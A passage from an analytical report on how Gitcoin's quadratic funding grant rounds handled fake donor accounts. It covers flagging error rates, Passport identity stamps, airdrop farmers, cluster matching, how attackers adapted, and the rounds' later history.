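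The subsidy kept honest projects from losing money to a rival's fakes or to a false accusation. But a project that had used fakes kept whatever they brought in, so faking was as profitable as before. The subsidy was also affordable only because the fakes had moved little money. In the earlier example, where 100 fake donors take half of a $10,000 matching pool from a community kitchen, the same policy would pay the kitchen $10,000 and the attacker $5,000.

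Around the eleventh round, in autumn 2021, the community stewards who approve each Gitcoin round's results voted to stop paying the subsidy and silence suspicious accounts instead. After that, flagging mistakes could cost honest projects money.

### How many real donors the flags silenced

Gitcoin estimated the number of fakes in a round by having reviewers judge a random sample of donors and applying the result to all donors. The table compares those estimates with the number of accounts Gitcoin flagged.

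| Round | Accounts flagged | Share of donors flagged | Estimated share of donors who were fake | Accounts flagged per estimated fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 853 | 5% | 6.4% | 0.83 |
| 12 | 8,100 | 28% | 16.4% | 1.70 |
| 13 | 2,071 | 12% | 14.1% | 0.84 |
| 14 | 16,073 | 36% | 22.1% | 1.62 |
| 15 | 9,176 | 23% | None published | Unknown |

Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* reports that the process flagged 16,073 accounts in the fourteenth round, while the reviewers' sample implied only 9,916 fakes. Even if the process caught every fake, it must also have flagged about 6,150 real donors, or 18% of the real ones. At the top of the estimate's range, 11,247 fakes, it would still have flagged 14% of real donors.

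Gitcoin was partly responsible for the excess flags. To save $10,000 to $15,000, it had cut human reviews from 12,000 in the previous round to 3,000, which left the program relying too heavily on fixed rules. Its fraud team doubted that the excess flags had changed the results much. That may be true of how the money was divided, but several thousand donors still lost their say in it.

These estimates share a weakness with audits that reuse the original evidence. The reviewers judged accounts by their online traces, so they would have counted a well-made fake as a real person, and the number of real donors silenced may be smaller than it looks. The estimates also depend on whether the sample includes accounts that people had already silenced by hand. Bernardineli (2021), in *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12*, estimated 4,753 fakes in that round without those accounts and 7,635 with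 them. The number of flags in excess of the estimated fakes is therefore either about 3,350 or 465.

The fifteenth round, in September 2022, has the most detailed figures on the effect on funding. Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* says that the silenced accounts had given $225,000 of the $1.3 million in donations, and estimates that Gitcoin avoided a fraud tax of $285,000. Removing the accounts raised matching funds by more than $1,000 each for 68 projects and lowered them by more than $1,000 each for 26 others. That pattern fits a few projects drawing money away from many, but it could also come from false flags concentrated on a few projects.

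In the same round, investigators found a ring of 33 connected projects set to receive about $250,000 in matching money. Fraudsters had invented recipients as well as donors, and reviewing the recipients protected almost as much money as silencing 9,176 accounts. Project reviewers also made mistakes, and 13 of the 24 projects that appealed against exclusion from the platform succeeded.

### Passport and its stamps

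In 2022 Gitcoin moved its identity checks into a separate tool, Gitcoin Passport. Donors collect "stamps", each showing that they control, for example, a social media account, a BrightID entry or an Ethereum account with a history. Passport turns the stamps into a score.

About 20,000 people used Passport in the fifteenth round, and 87% of them scored highly enough for a bonus. But Gitcoin's *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* found that many of their linked accounts were little used. Almost all users had linked a Twitter account, but fewer than half of those accounts had posted more than ten times. Every user had linked a GitHub account, but fewer than a tenth had five or more projects on it. Gitcoin noted that sellers offer such bare accounts in bulk, though some honest donors may have seen no reason to collect more than the minimum.

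Passports were also more common among the accounts that Gitcoin silenced, 58% of which had one, than among other donors. If all the Passport users gave in the round, the software silenced about 27% of donors with a Passport and 20% of those without. Gitcoin concluded that Passport alone was not yet a robust defence.

The most promising stamp went to people who had deposited GTC, Gitcoin's own digital token, and locked it up. They closely resembled donors whom Gitcoin knew to be real. But they had held the token before it helped their score, and Gitcoin expected attackers to start buying it once they saw the benefit.

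Gitcoin later set a minimum score for receiving any match. In the nineteenth round, in late 2023, the minimum was 15 points, and a higher score earned a larger match. According to Gitcoin's *GG19 Program Round Results*, 76% of 44,600 accounts qualified, which left about 10,700 without a match. Joel_m and umarkhaneth calculated that the stamps had changed where only about $9,600 of the $600,000 pool went, compared with having no check. The effect was small apparently because the excluded donors had spread their gifts much as everyone else did. Some of the excluded accounts surely belonged to real people.

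### Donors who hoped for a reward

In June 2023 Gitcoin held its first Citizens Round, which had a $20,000 pool to reward people who had already done useful work for its community. About 17,000 donors gave $82,968 to 33 projects, an average of $1.45 per donation. Gitcoin then found that over half of the donors were "airdrop farmers".

An airdrop gives digital tokens, which can be valuable, to accounts that have used a service. Airdrop farmers use new services in the hope of qualifying. Gitcoin identified them by their payment histories, which showed that they routinely used whatever seemed likely to bring a reward. An enthusiast who likes trying new services might have a similar history.

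Gitcoin's finding that over half of the Citizens Round donors were farmers is not a fraud rate, because a farmer can be a real person with one account. Gitcoin's rules treat one person farming from a single account as legitimate, and even a perfect identity check would let through someone who gives $1.45 of their own money from their only account. Someone who does the same from fifty accounts is running a Sybil attack. Gitcoin found that many of the donors were bots and silenced some of them, but it did not report how many farmers had more than one account.

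Farmers still undermine quadratic funding because it treats a donation as a sign that the donor values the project, while they donate to projects they expect to hand out tokens. They do little harm if they spread their donations evenly, but when they crowd into projects that hint at a giveaway, they draw matching funds away from others.

The organisers had named three contributors as examples of the people they wanted to reward. Those three received a total of $507 in matching money, while four well-known projects each received the $2,000 maximum. In their later review, the organisers blamed both the farmers and the advantage of famous names, and said that quadratic funding had mostly failed to identify the work they valued.

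Projects as a group may nevertheless have come out ahead. If the farmers gave as much as other donors, they brought in more than $41,000, twice the size of the pool they were distorting. Umarkhaneth was asked whether Gitcoin should try to attract them and thought it should not. In a more typical round, with a $100,000 pool and $20,000 in gifts, a farmer directs about $5 of matching money with each dollar given. The farmers also did not stay. Gitcoin counted only 1,350 donors in the second Citizens Round, and it thought the results were much better. But it had also limited the round to individuals, changed the matching formula and moved to a different payment network, so nobody can tell which change helped.

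### Changing the formula instead of the donors

In the nineteenth round, Gitcoin adopted cluster matching, which gives less matching money for donations from people who support the same projects as one another. Gitcoin estimated that, with the new formula, its method of silencing accounts would have improved the results by only 5% to 20%, so it dropped the method. It had kept the detection rules secret so that attackers could not evade them, but this also meant that donors could not check them.

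Joel_m and umarkhaneth reran the round with different defences, including a new version of Passport that scores an account from its payment history and requires nothing from the donor.

| Defence | Matching money moved | Share of the $600,000 pool |
|---|---|---|
| Passport stamps | $9,600 | 1.6% |
| Passport's payment-history model | $82,000 | 14% |
| Cluster matching | $180,000 | 30% |
| Cluster matching and the model together | $227,000 | 38% |

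The stamps figure compares a round using stamps with a round using no check, while the cluster-matching figures compare cluster matching with plain quadratic funding that already used stamps. These figures don't measure whether the money went to the right projects. To judge that, a member of the team gave each project a legitimacy score from 1 to 5, which the two writers called a "hand-wavey approximation". The new defences shifted money towards projects with high scores, but those scores are one colleague's opinion.

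They also simulated attacks on an earlier round with just over 4,000 donors. In the simulation, the ten biggest donors to each project split their gifts among up to 100 accounts each. Under cluster matching, 1,000 extra accounts raised a project's share of the funding by at most 0.2 percentage points. These fake accounts all copied the donor who created them, unlike the two accounts in the earlier example. Joel_m acknowledged that other strategies might work.

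In real rounds, cluster matching cut the match of the most suspicious projects by up to 85%, but some still collected thousands of dollars. Many of these projects published guides to earning free tokens or seemed likely to issue a token themselves. More than half of the money that cluster matching moved came from the community and education category, where Gitcoin had let donors do most of the choosing. The invitation-only category accounted for 15%. Umarkhaneth concluded that Gitcoin should keep such projects out before a round begins.

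Miller and colleagues report that organisers chose cluster matching for 89% of Gitcoin's rounds in the year and a half after its introduction, and that the formula had distributed just over $4 million. Six of the eight volunteer organisers they interviewed thought the old formula gave too much to the most popular projects. These findings show that organisers liked the new formula, but they don't show that it stopped fraud. The interviewers had also designed the new formula, which is a limitation of the interview evidence.

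### Who lost under the new rules

In its twentieth round, in spring 2024, Gitcoin used both cluster matching and the payment-history model. According to Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results*, the model classified 42% of accounts as very likely to be fake. Those accounts had given 23% of the donated money, and Gitcoin matched none of it. Gitcoin admitted that the model sometimes misclassifies new users as fake, but published no estimate of how often.

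The model relies on people's past activity on Ethereum, so it disadvantages newcomers most. One organiser complained that a community new to Ethereum would apparently get no matching funds. A member of Gitcoin's team agreed that this was a gap and said the team would first improve the system for experienced users. The problem would be worse for a relief fund that copied this approach, since most flood victims have no payment history on a blockchain.

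Several projects could not understand their results. WalletX had the most donors in its category (689) and raised the most money, but came second in matching funds. BerryLab ranked twentieth by donors and forty-sixth by match. Joel_m explained that the matching formula favours people who give to several projects, so supporters who come to Gitcoin for one project count for less.

The developer of another project, ICDevs, found 46 almost identical donations from accounts that seemed to have spread money across about 100 projects, and wondered if these donations had lowered the project's match. Gitcoin replied that more than 80% of the project's donors had passed the model, and suspected that the donors were too similar in what they supported. Joel_m promised to look into whether the project would have received a larger match with fewer donations. If so, a rival could harm a project by donating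 to it.

### How attackers adapted

In the early rounds, Ethereum's transaction fees happened to make every fake donation more expensive. From the seventh round, Gitcoin also accepted payments on a cheaper network, which made attacks cheaper too. Gitcoin concluded that it would have to raise the price of an identity instead.

Attackers also learned to imitate ordinary donors. Many gave small sums to legitimate projects to hide their donations to their own. When Gitcoin asked for linked accounts, some apparently bought the most basic accounts that would pass. Others could pay real people for credentials, as operators did on Idena. Gitcoin had accepted Idena credentials since its ninth round, but it has not published how many bought this way were used in its rounds.

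Other projects attracted real donors for the wrong reasons. Gitcoin's fraud team found influencers who had been paid to announce that a project would probably reward its donors with tokens. An identity check would not stop this, just as it would not stop the bribed neighbours in the earlier example.

In *GCP-015*, Jeremy and Umar acknowledged that knowing little about how attackers worked limited Gitcoin's defence. They proposed a special $5,000 round in which attackers could collect the money by breaking in with at least 100 accounts and explaining how they did it.

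Most of the recorded attacks needed only simple scripts, but Gitcoin's founder, Kevin Owocki, expects AI to change that. In *Identity Infrastructure* (2026), he argues that language models can build convincing profiles and activity histories on many platforms, and that the cost of making such identities is falling faster than the cost of detecting them. He gives no measurements, and Gitcoin does not appear to have counted AI-run donors. His argument matters for Passport's stamps because the weak accounts in 2022 stood out for having few posts and little code. An obvious remedy was to require more of both, but software can now write them. An account's payment history is harder to fake because each transaction carries a fee, although the fee is small on cheaper networks.

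### What became of the rounds

The Holonym Foundation, which develops identity technology, bought Passport from Gitcoin in February 2025 and renamed it Human Passport. Passport had more than 2 million users at the time, according to Kyle (2025) in *From Gitcoin Passport to Human Passport*.

Quadratic funding is now one of several methods Gitcoin uses. The twenty-third round, in 2025, distributed over $1.3 million through quadratic funding and retroactive grants, which pay for work already done. Gitcoin dissolved its Grants Lab unit in the middle of that year. In the twenty-fourth round, in October, a separate donation platform called Giveth hosted the quadratic funding, while other groups ran different methods.

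*Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026), a draft for comment from early 2026, proposed replacing the large general rounds with smaller campaigns, each with a single theme, selected entrants and payments that depend on progress. It gave the risk of irrelevance as the main reason, so it is not evidence that fraud defeated the rounds. Selecting entrants would still protect the money from fake donors, because funding would depend more on the judgment of a committee or expert council than on the number of accounts. At the end of November 2026, members of Gitcoin's forum were still discussing new ways to keep fakes out.

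The people who built the defences do not claim to have solved the problem. Miller announced the 2025 paper in *New ACM article*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, where he said that cluster matching was not perfect and asked for criticism. Joel_m and umarkhaneth accept that cluster matching, like any formula based only on donations, cannot fully resist fake identities.

Owocki goes further and calls identity the "binding constraint" on every democratic way of sharing out money. He would fund better verification before more new formulas. That verification would combine independent evidence, some of it gathered in person, and require stronger proof where more money is at stake. Gitcoin's figures support only part of this. Its stamps moved far less money than the change of formula did, so more checks of the same kind would probably achieve little. Gitcoin has never required donors to appear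 in person, so its records cannot show how well that would work.
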